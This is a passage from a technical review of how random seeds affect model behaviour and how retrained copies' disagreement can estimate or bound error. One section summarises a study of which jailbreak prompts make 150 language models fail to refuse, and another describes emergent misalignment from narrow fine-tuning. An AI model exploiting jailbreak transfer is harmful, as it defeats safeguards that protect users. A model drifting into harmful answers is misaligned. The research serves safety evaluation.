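The ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on undistorted ones. A developer could not have found the copies that did best on distorted pictures by picking those with the best ordinary scores, because none of the correlations between ordinary and distorted scores was statistically distinguishable from zero. The distortion that produced the most variation also depended on the model. BiT varied most on pictures with altered contrast, even though it was far more accurate on them than ResNet-50.

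Pairs of ResNet-50 copies also disagreed more often on ObjectNet, giving different labels to 50.9% of its pictures, compared with 16.0% of ImageNet pictures. Part of this rise may reflect the fall in accuracy from 76% to 26%.

The other experiment used BERT, a 2018 language model that developers adapt to a particular task by training it further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models with 20 more seeds. One task was to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. For the stress test, the researchers used sentence templates from an earlier study. Each sentence identified one of the two people by profession, and its wording made the right answer clear whatever the pronoun's gender. D'Amour and colleagues measured how much each model's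 answer still depended on gender, then correlated this with the real percentage of women in each profession.

The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models, about as wide a spread as the 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier work had found among different types of model. So two copies with the same accuracy could rely on a stereotype to quite different degrees. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to cluster, so some of the difference was already present before fine-tuning.

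### Why accuracy hardly moves

Test scores vary a little between seeds, but the copy with the best score is not necessarily the best model. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test images in half. The runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their higher scores were mostly luck.

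The reason is that the runs make their errors almost independently. Across the 60,000 runs, 36.2% classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% another. If success on one had nothing to do with success on the other, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and in fact 21.83% did. Under independence, the test score behaves like the average of many separate biased coin flips. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of the runs gets image $i$ wrong, the variance of the score over $n$ images is

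$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

For the CIFAR-10 test set, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Only the excess can come from some runs being better than others in general. Jordan estimates how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images by subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance and multiplying by $n/(n-1)$. The resulting standard deviation is 0.033 points.

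Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers. After longer training, pairs of networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the 10,000 test images. Gains on some of these images almost exactly offset losses on others, so accuracy is a poor measure of what the seed changed. A developer who retrains a model and sees the same score may still have changed the answer for one user in twenty.

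The earlier experiments on underspecification used different inputs, so Jordan's result does not contradict them. When Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points for pictures like those in training, 0.179 for ObjectNet and 0.257 for a set of sketches. The ObjectNet figure is close to the 0.2 points that D'Amour and colleagues found for a related network. Jordan does not know why the spread grows when the inputs move away from the training data. The spread clearly depends on the kind of change, since pixelation produced ten times the spread of ObjectNet.

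Jordan also found an exception that involves no such change, after fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on only 3,668 labelled sentence pairs. The standard deviation of underlying accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Some runs of the larger model really were better than others, so training it several times and keeping the best run would have helped.

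### Certified robustness

Robustness to small changes in the input can vary far more between seeds than accuracy does. A classifier is certified as robust on an image if a program called a verifier proves that no alteration of up to ε per pixel changes its answer. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and ten to detect frost in a NASA set of images of the Martian surface. The networks in each group differed only in their seed. Le and Cao gave the verifier up to five minutes per image to prove each network's robustness on the first 100 test images.

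Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points across the MNIST networks and 0.198 points across the Mars networks. The table shows the spread in certified robustness at each ε. The last column comes from a check like Jordan's, in which Le and Cao compared the networks' results on the first 50 images with those on the other 50.

| Dataset | ε | Images certified, mean | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Correlation between halves |
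|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

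(These correlations come from the paper's results. Its discussion of related work instead gives 96.3% for one dataset and 45.5% for the other, but the first number does not appear among the results and the second is not the lowest value for Mars.)

On MNIST, the spread is much too large to come from chance in the choice of test images. Jordan's formula shows that if each network's successes on different images were independent, the standard deviation over 100 images could not exceed 5 points. The observed value at ε = 0.007 is 28.9 points, and networks that did well on one half of the images nearly always did well on the other. An advantage in certified robustness from a lucky seed on MNIST therefore persists on new images, unlike an advantage in accuracy.

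The contrast between 0.057 and 28.9 partly reflects how the experiment was set up. Le and Cao stopped training each MNIST network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which by itself pushes the accuracies close together. They also tested values of ε at which the share of certified images drops steeply, by about 30 points on average each time ε increases by 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or about one seventh of ε, in how large a change the networks can withstand. That is still substantial, but much less dramatic than the 28.9 figure suggests. Some of the spread could also come from how easy the networks are to analyse, because an image without a certificate may be one on which the verifier ran out of time.

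The Mars results are weaker evidence. For most values of ε, the spread is close to the 5 points that independent successes could produce, and independence would also explain the low correlations. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.311 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may not stay lucky on this dataset. They may be right, but their data are too limited to tell. They call the work preliminary and plan to test more seeds, sizes and architectures.

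Researchers still have good reason to train more than once. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, smaller than the highest standard deviation on either dataset, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. If each method is trained only once, a difference between two methods could easily be due to the random seeds.

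### Jailbreaks across 150 language models

For a language model, the corresponding security question is which jailbreaks work, meaning which prompts get the model to comply with requests it should refuse. Developers and outside testers normally try jailbreaks on one finished model and attribute the results to its training data and safety training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* whether a second pretraining run on the same data would produce a model with the same weaknesses.

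Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public family of language models pretrained on 25 different data recipes. A recipe is a source of text together with the rules for filtering and mixing it. For each recipe, DataDecide offers three models with 1 billion parameters (weights), each trained with a different pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues ran the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, twice on every model, using a different post-training seed each time. This seed changed only the order of the examples. The result was 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

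Each model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public collections 20 times at temperature 1. An automatic judge labelled the replies, and the researchers computed how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. To compare two models, they correlated these rates across the prompts, using Spearman's correction to remove sampling noise. The table gives the average correlation for three kinds of pair, along with other measures of how well one model's results carry over to another.

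| Measure | Same pretraining run, different post-training seed | Same recipe, different pretraining run | Different recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation across prompts | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Non-refusal rate on the first model's most effective tenth of prompts, relative to the first model | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
| A prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model also does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
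| The best attack template stays the best | 67% | 27% | – |
| A lead of 10 to 20 points between two templates reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Repeating post-training hardly changed which prompts worked. Repeating pretraining on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three conditions ranked the same way in all 25 recipes. The small effect of changing the data is surprising, because one would expect models trained on different text to differ much more than models trained on the same text in a different order.

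A correlation of 0.811 is still high. If an attacker takes the tenth of prompts that work best on one model and tries them on a model from another pretraining run, they work only about 7% less often. Much of this agreement arises because all the models tend to refuse the plainest requests and fail under the strongest templates. A template is standard text into which an attacker can insert different requests. Chang and colleagues took a subset of 1,212 prompts that combined 91 templates with 300 requests, then subtracted the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request to leave the effect of each particular combination. The gap between the first two kinds of pair then grew from 0.210 to 0.525, so the pretraining run matters most for which combinations succeed.

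Rankings of attacks depend on the random seed. The best of the 91 templates on one model was still the best on a model from another pretraining run in only 27% of pairs. The best template also lost its place in a third of the pairs that shared a pretraining run, because of sampling noise and the new post-training seed. Large leads are more stable. When one template led another by more than 20 points, the order reversed in 8.9% of pairs with different pretraining runs and 0.05% of pairs with the same one. If one attack beats another by 10 points on a single model, there is about a one in four chance that the order will reverse on a retrained copy.

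A model's pattern of weaknesses is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Using a model's non-refusal rates, Chang and colleagues always picked out the other model from the same run among 75 candidates. With only 50 random prompts, they still succeeded in 98% of attempts. Identifying the data recipe of a model from an unseen pretraining run was much harder. They succeeded for 24 of 50 models, compared with 2 expected by chance.

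### How often the models fail

The data recipe matters more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's non-refusal rate over all the jailbreak prompts and split the variance between models by source. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance (95% interval 12 to 70%), the pretraining run within a recipe for 32% (16 to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11 to 37%). The intervals are so wide that even the order of the three is uncertain.

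Training one model on each of two datasets can mislead a developer about which dataset produces safer models. In 23.4% of such comparisons, the two models ranked in the opposite order to their recipes' averages over all six models. The typical error in estimating a recipe's average from one model was 3.44 points, about as large as the standard deviation between recipes (3.5 points). Using three pretraining runs reduced the error to 1.99 points.

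### How far the jailbreak result extends

The weakest part of the study is the judge, a model called WildGuard. According to its labels, the models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time. After checking a sample by hand, Chang and colleagues estimated the true figure at 27.8%, so nearly half of the apparent failures were labelling errors. Such errors could also make models from the same pretraining run look too similar, if the judge mislabels their nearly identical refusals.

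To test for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models without knowing which model had written each reply or how the judge had labelled it. Using their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for pairs from the same pretraining run than for other pairs, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294. Using the judge's labels for the same replies, the difference was 0.203. The effect therefore does not depend on the judge, though the judge's labels may inflate it.

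Chang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with smaller models and with other safety data, in both cases using one data recipe. The result held up well within this family of models. The gap between the first two correlations was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters and 0.211 for those with 300 million, compared with 0.171 for the 1-billion-parameter models trained on that recipe. With different refusal examples in post-training, the gap was 0.178 instead of 0.175.

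It is unknown whether this finding holds for much larger models or for other model families. Companies' leading models have many more parameters and much more elaborate safety training, either of which could make different runs more alike. The three sizes tested don't show a clear trend to extrapolate. Testing larger models would be expensive, because pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model once can take about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

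### Running the same seed again

If the seed determines which jailbreaks work, reusing it should reproduce the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the DataDecide models twice more with the original code, data and seed. They checked that the starting weights were bit-for-bit identical. Only the hardware, the software and the rounding errors of parallel computation differed.

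Models from these repeated runs correlated with each other and with the original at an average of 0.844. For the same data recipe, the average was 0.985 within one pretraining run and 0.814 across different pretraining seeds. Repeating the seed therefore closed only 0.030 of the 0.171 gap between these two averages, or about a sixth. The new hardware does not seem to explain the remaining gap. The correlation between the two repeated runs, which used the same kind of machine, was only 0.011 higher than the correlation between the first of them and the original, and the interval for that difference included zero.

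They also made two runs that each shared only the starting weights or only the order of the text with an original run. Sharing either one had no measurable effect. Pairs with the same starting weights and pairs with the same text order both correlated at 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs with neither in common.

Jordan's experiments with image classifiers suggest why the seed has so little control over the result. Jordan trained pairs of networks from the same seed, using software that would normally make them identical, but multiplied one weight in one network by 1.001 before training. After a long training run, the two disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, while pairs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. In shorter runs, changing the weight had less effect, with disagreement of 7.0 to 7.5%, compared with about 8.5% for different seeds. Training amplifies tiny differences, much as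 small differences in today's air pressure lead to different weather in a month. A rounding error on a graphics processor early in training can presumably have the same effect.

Recording the seed lets developers recreate a model's particular strengths and weaknesses only if they can also make every calculation come out identically. Otherwise, they have to keep the weights to get the same behaviour again. The term "seed-fragile" is slightly misleading for behaviour that changes on retraining, since that behaviour may change just as much when the seed stays the same.

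In long training runs, it may not be useful to ask which source of randomness causes disagreement. When Jordan varied only the starting weights, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 when all the sources varied. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, reach a different conclusion from smaller pools of 100 models. They varied the starting weights, the order of the data and dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training) one at a time. Then they kept the models whose accuracy was close to the best and counted the inputs on which at least two disagreed. Varying the starting weights often led to the most disagreement, even though it often left fewer models to compare.

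The two results don't directly conflict, because one measures the spread of accuracy and the other measures disagreement on individual inputs. Jordan also found that the sources have separate effects when training is short. Apicella and colleagues warn that models that give the same label may base it on different parts of the input, as estimated by methods that score each part's contribution. Two networks that agree on every test image could therefore still disagree if someone changes one of those parts.

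### Pretraining seeds and later seeds

The jailbreak study attributes far more to pretraining than to later training. According to Chang and colleagues, an earlier study of BERT by Zhong and colleagues (2021) found the reverse, with a new fine-tuning seed adding more disagreement in task predictions than a new pretraining seed.

A closer look at the statistics from the BERT experiment on stereotypes supports the same conclusion. D'Amour and colleagues report an F statistic, which compares the variation between pretraining seeds with the variation among models that share one. For reliance on gender, it was 7.91 in the pronoun task and 9.66 in a second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. These values show that the pretraining seed matters, but each pretraining seed had 20 fine-tuned models, and averaging over that many makes even a modest effect stand out. Converted into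 shares of the variance, the values imply that the pretraining seed accounted for about 26% in the first task and 30% in the second, and the fine-tuning seed for the rest. Both shares are rough estimates because there were only five pretraining seeds.

The most likely explanation for the contrast is that the later seed controlled much more in the BERT studies. Fine-tuning BERT for a new task usually means adding an output layer with random weights and training on a fairly small set of labels, sometimes only a few hundred. The seed sets those weights as well as the order of the examples. The results can be unstable, as the 2-point spread in accuracy among Jordan's large BERT models shows. In the jailbreak study, post-training kept the whole pretrained model, added no new layer and used a large collection of examples, and its seed changed only their order. A tester should therefore not assume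 that pretraining always matters more. For a classifier fine-tuned on a small dataset, repeating the fine-tuning takes little compute and may reveal most of the variation. In the jailbreak study, repeating only the post-training would have missed most of the variation in refusals.

Chang and colleagues cite two recent studies in which changes to the later stages of training did affect safety. In Fraser and colleagues (2025), the seed of harmless fine-tuning changed how harmful a model was overall. Lu and colleagues (2026) varied the text in the last 1% of a single pretraining run, gave each version identical post-training, and found that the resulting models differed in what they refused. Neither result conflicts with the correlation of 0.984, which describes the pattern of failures across prompts and would stay high if one model failed more often on all of them.

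More worryingly, the seed may affect the broad aims a model acts on as well as its responses to particular prompts. The best-known example of narrow training having such a broad effect is emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model in this way drew on a pattern of internal activity that was already present. When Nadaf blocked that pattern during fine-tuning, the share of misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to zero. Versions fine-tuned separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice also shared a direction in their internal activity, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 by chance.

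All of these versions started from the same model, so their similarity fits the idea that the starting model largely determines what later training brings out. Nadaf used only one pretraining run, so we don't know whether a second run on the same data would produce the same pattern. The result also provides little evidence about later seeds, because the 27.7% figure pools replies from three seeds and its interval of 21.3 to 34.6% does not show how far apart the three were.

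## What disagreement reveals about error rates

Comparing retrained copies of a model shows which of its answers depend on chance. For some image classifiers, it also shows roughly how often the model is wrong, without needing labels for the test pictures. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers on the same pictures with different random seeds. The rate at which a pair disagreed was close to the error rate of each classifier.

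Two models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that disagreement is close to the error rate, here 10%, when the two models learn from separate sets of examples. Jiang and colleagues found only slightly less disagreement between models that learn from the same set, although one would expect much less. The table shows their averages over 100 classifiers trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

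| What differed between the models | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training pictures | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training pictures | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Across three image datasets and many training settings, models trained on the same images typically had an error rate between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate. Disagreement therefore tends to underestimate error somewhat, but it still tracked small differences in error between settings, such as different network widths.

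### Why the two rates can match

The explanation is calibration. Predictions are calibrated if answers given with probability p are correct in a share p of cases. For an ensemble, the share of members that vote for an answer can serve as its probability. If 70% of a calibrated ensemble's members vote "cat" on each of a thousand pictures, about 700 of those pictures should show cats.

With two classes, the proof takes only a few lines. Consider all the pictures on which a share $p$ of the ensemble votes "cat" and the rest vote "dog". Two members drawn at random disagree if one votes "cat" and the other "dog", which happens with probability

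$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

Now compare one random member with the truth. By calibration, a share $p$ of these pictures show cats, and the member gets each of them wrong with probability $1-p$. The remaining share $1-p$ show dogs, and the member gets each of those wrong with probability $p$. Its error rate is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

The two rates match for every value of $p$, so they also match when averaged over all the pictures. On pictures with a 70/30 vote, for example, both are 42%.

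In other words, among pictures with the same vote, the true labels have the same distribution as the members' answers. On average, a member therefore disagrees with another member as often as it disagrees with the true label.

The argument extends to more classes. Let $v_k(x)$ be the share of members that choose class $k$ on input $x$, whose true class is $y$. The average disagreement and error are

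$$1 - \mathbb{E}\sum_k v_k(x)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \mathbb{E}\sum_k v_k(x)\,\mathbf{1}[y=k].$$

If the ensemble is calibrated for each class, then among inputs with $v_k(x) = q$, a fraction $q$ belong to class $k$. Replacing $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ with its average therefore turns the second expression into the first.

Strictly, the result concerns averages over all the models the training recipe could produce. In practice, it usually holds approximately for a single pair of models, which surprised Jiang and colleagues. Jordan's finding that accuracy hardly changes between runs suggests that this is because luck on individual pictures averages out over a large test set.

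The proof does not depend on seeds or retraining, so it applies equally to a single calibrated model. If a tester samples two answers from that model, they will differ as often as a sampled answer is wrong. Retraining is useful here because individual neural networks tend to be overconfident, while the votes of several are usually better calibrated.

### How the equality fails

Suppose an ensemble of two-class classifiers receives 1,000 inputs. On 900 of them every member is right, and on the other 100 the members split evenly. Two random members disagree on half of those 100 inputs, and a random member is wrong on half of them, so the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 5%.

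Suppose that 40 of the 900 unanimous answers are wrong, perhaps because every member learned the same misleading cue from the training data. A random member now makes 40 + 50 = 90 errors, or 9%, while disagreement stays at 5%. The ensemble is no longer calibrated, because its members all agree on 900 inputs but are right on only 860 of them (95.6%). Training more copies would not help, since they would presumably give the same answers on those inputs.

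The gap between disagreement and error rates can be much larger for real classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50, and pairs of these copies disagreed on 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs. A tester who assumed that the two rates were equal would have expected about 49% accuracy on these photographs, but the actual accuracy was 26%.

Jiang and colleagues also tried the comparison on unfamiliar data, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately except in three cases: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. It is encouraging that so many combinations worked, but a tester with unlabelled sketches could not have known that hers was one of the exceptions.

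Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, raise this difficulty as a general objection. They trained 25 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10's test pictures and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. They then measured calibration as they gradually included pictures on which the classifiers disagreed more. Calibration worsened as disagreement grew, even on CIFAR-10, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. So calibration, which the proof requires, is weakest on the inputs where a tester most wants an estimate.

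She also needs labels to check the condition, and if she had them she could count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted this point and added the caveat to the final version of their paper.

Kirsch and Gal also give a simpler reading of the theorem. The disagreement rate, $1 - \mathbb{E}\sum_k v_k(x)^2$, is the error rate that the ensemble's votes predict if one treats them as probabilities. Disagreement therefore equals error when this prediction is right on average. On this reading, disagreement is not an independent check on the ensemble's confidence, because it is that same confidence expressed as a rate.

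In their experiment, though, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off as disagreement grew, and error rose almost in a straight line. Calibration was getting worse, so it can't explain why the relation stayed steady. A tester might still be able to use a regular relation between error and disagreement even if the two aren't equal, provided she can work out what the relation is.

### Agreement-on-the-line

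Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to do this for neural networks. They built on an earlier observation by Miller and colleagues, who plotted each model's accuracy on the kind of data it learned from against its accuracy on a new kind of data. For many pairs of datasets, the points for many models fell almost exactly on a straight line.

The line would let a tester predict any model's accuracy on the new data, but fitting it requires labels for that data. Baek and colleagues noticed that the *agreement* between pairs of models, which is one minus their disagreement rate, often falls on nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so the tester can fit the line to agreement and then use it for accuracy:

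1. Take at least three models whose accuracy on the old kind of data is known.
2. For every pair, compute the agreement on the old inputs and on the new, unlabelled ones.
3. Transform each rate with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Fit a line through the pairs, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{new agreement}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old agreement}) + b$.
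4. If the points lie close to the line, use the same $a$ and $b$ to convert each model's old accuracy into an estimate of its new accuracy.

CIFAR-10.1, for example, is a later set of pictures whose collectors tried to repeat the procedure used for CIFAR-10. The line fitted to agreement between models has slope $a = 0.857$ and intercept $b = -0.205$. For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$. The line maps this to 1.205, an estimated accuracy of 88.6% on the new pictures. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

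A refined version also uses each model's agreement with the others on the new data. Each pair of models gives an equation for their average accuracy on the transformed scale, and solving all the equations together estimates each model's accuracy. The table compares this version with the simpler method of using the agreement rate as the accuracy. R² measures how well the line fits the agreement data, with 1 for a perfect fit, and the last two columns give the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

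| New data | R² | Agreement taken as accuracy | Agreement-on-the-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 5.98 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another repeat collection) | 0.996 | 5.42 | 3.93 |
| ImageNetV2 (a repeat of ImageNet) | 0.993 | 6.70 | 2.06 |
| fMoW (satellite images, other times and regions) | 0.995 | 8.99 | 1.30 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in other places) | 0.424 | 7.35 | 4.95 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from other hospitals) | 0.226 | 6.79 | 5.47 |

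The method did badly on the last two datasets, but the tester could have predicted this from the low R², which can be computed without labels. The equality of error and disagreement has no such check, so this is the method's main advantage over it. The method also doesn't require calibration or models with the same architecture. Baek and colleagues got usable estimates from copies saved at different points in a single training run, with average errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2. But nobody has explained why the two lines should coincide, and in their tests the lines coincided only for neural networks. For older methods such as random forests, agreement sometimes followed a line, but not the same line as accuracy.

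*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the widest test so far, applied ten methods of predicting performance to 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. It scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method ranks the models by accuracy in exactly the right order and −1 if it reverses that order. Agreement-on-the-line scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, one more than the next-best method.

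Yu and colleagues also conclude that the method doesn't necessarily rely on calibration. Calibration was much worse on photographs of cells from new laboratory batches than on artistic renderings of ImageNet objects. Yet agreement ranked the models better on the cells, with a correlation of 0.979, than on the renderings, with 0.926.

This result partly answers Kirsch and Gal. Two datasets are weak evidence, though, and a method can rank models well without estimating their accuracy well. If it overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points, its rank correlation would still be 1. The result gives developers some reason to use the method to choose the best of several models for unlabelled data, but they can't tell from the ranking whether the best one is good enough to use.

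Some of the rankings also failed badly. The correlation was −0.637 on Camelyon17 and −0.530 on a set of chest X-rays, so the top-ranked model would have tended to be a poor one. The X-ray test used only the group of patients on whom models usually do worst. Two other tests, one with photographs of birds and one with faces, also used only such a group, and their correlations were only 0.473 and 0.162. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models are overconfident on these groups. In the faces dataset, for instance, most blond people are women, and models confidently label blond men as not blond. Models that share this mistake agree with each other even though they are wrong.

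### Models that start from the same pretrained network

Baek and colleagues mostly used networks trained from scratch. Developers now more often briefly fine-tune a large pretrained model, and copies made this way are much more similar to each other. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines whether the method still works for such copies.

The experiments compared three ways of making the copies differ: random starting weights for the new output layer, a different order of the training examples, and a different random tenth of the examples. One experiment trained only a new output layer on top of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. Other experiments fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about a passage or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates,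 as a percentage of the true score.

| What differed | CLIP, distorted pictures | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer's starting weights | 14.64 | 6.34 | 3.48 | 11.70 |
| Order of examples | 37.01 | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Choice of examples | 35.85 | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

Only the random output layer worked reliably. With the other two, the copies agreed almost as much on the new data as on the old, so the fitted line implied little drop in accuracy. This failure is more dangerous than the one on Camelyon17 because the usual warning sign, a poor linear fit, is missing. In the CLIP experiments the agreement points still lay close to a straight line, so a tester who checked only R² would have accepted a far too optimistic estimate.

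The result fits the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, where reordering the post-training examples hardly changed which attacks worked. Reordering is probably the easiest way to produce several copies of a language model, but it seems to be a poor way to get copies whose disagreement is informative.

Mixing different pretrained language models gave better results. Fine-tuned versions of Llama, GPT-2 and OPT, which were pretrained on different mixtures of text, fell on a single line for both accuracy and agreement. For questions about Amazon reviews, estimates from a mixed collection were off by 3.61% on average, while the raw agreement rate was off by 26.46%. The method did not work reliably on pretrained models without fine-tuning. The study also did not test long written answers, which are most of what people now ask language models for.

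### Bounding the error instead of estimating it

An error estimate that is right on average can still be far too low for a developer's particular dataset. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) tries to replace the estimate with an upper limit on the error. Its method trains a second model, called a critic, to disagree with the first as much as possible, rather than relying on the two to disagree by chance.

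The critic has to agree with the original model on the old data and disagree with it on the new data. Its success is the disagreement discrepancy. For a model $f$ and a critic $c$,

$$\Delta(f,c) = d_{new}(f,c) - d_{old}(f,c),$$

where $d$ is the disagreement rate on each kind of data.

The link to error comes from treating the true labels as if they were the answers of another model, $y^*$. An error is then a disagreement with $y^*$, so by definition

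$$\text{error}_{new}(f) = \text{error}_{old}(f) + \Delta(f, y^*).$$

The last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that it is no larger than $\Delta(f,c)$ for the critic they find, because they found the critic by deliberately searching for disagreement with $f$, whereas the true labels were not chosen that way. They remark that if the true labels were the worst possible ones, models would score exactly 0% on new data, which doesn't happen.

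Under this assumption, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{error}_{new}(f) \le \widehat{\text{error}}_{old}(f) + \hat\Delta(f,c) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{old}+4n_{new})\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{old}\,n_{new}}}.$$

The hats mark values measured on a sample, and $n_{old}$ and $n_{new}$ are the numbers of inputs in the two samples. Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of the old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the old data and 25% of the new, a discrepancy of 22 points. With 10,000 inputs in each sample and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root adds 3.4 points, so the model's error on the new data should be at most 33.4%. If the tester had only 68 new inputs, as in a few of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the square root would add about 19 points.

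They tested the bound on 11 image datasets, using critics that were linear functions of either the original model's internal features or its output scores. The table compares the bound with a popular method that estimates accuracy as the share of new inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on the old data. The figures are for ordinary training and exclude a special type described below.

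| Method | Average distance from true error (points) | True error within the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 | 30.0% |
| Bound, using output scores | 15.0 | 98.9% |
| Bound, using internal features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Bound, using output scores, without the square root | 8.3 | 75.6% |

The confidence method's estimates were closer to the true error on average, but they were too low in 70% of cases. The bound was almost never too low, but it overstated the error by 15 or 28 points. The better choice depends on how serious a mistake would be, and someone deciding whether to use a classifier in a hospital would probably want the bound.

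Rosenfeld and Garg show that their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the sampling term, so making the assumption is almost the same as assuming the result. They also point out that no method can bound the error on new data without assuming something. The advantage of their assumption over calibration is that one can reason about when it will fail. Domain-adversarial training methods, for example, deliberately make a model's internal features look the same on old and new data. A critic given only those features will therefore find a small discrepancy whether or not the model makes many errors. As Rosenfeld and Garg predicted, the bound based on output scores held in only 75% of cases for models trained this way. The more pessimistic version based on internal features still held in all of them.

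### When the critic doesn't disagree enough

The bound also depends on training the critic well. Training adjusts weights in small steps, and a small step usually leaves the number of disagreements unchanged, so the discrepancy itself gives no direction for improvement. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train on a smooth substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that even with unlimited data, a critic can do as well as possible on this substitute, or on a similar one, and still not have the largest possible discrepancy.

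A short calculation shows how this happens. Take an input that occurs with density $p_{old}$ in the old data and $p_{new}$ in the new. To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with the model whenever $p_{new} > p_{old}$. With $K$ classes, let $z$ be the critic's score for the model's answer minus its score for the other classes, which are all equal at the optimum. The critic agrees if $z$ is positive. The substitute, in the form that Marchant and colleagues analyse, then tells the critic to minimise

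$$p_{old}\ln\!\left(1+(K-1)e^{-z}\right) + p_{new}\ln\!\left(1+e^{z}\right).$$

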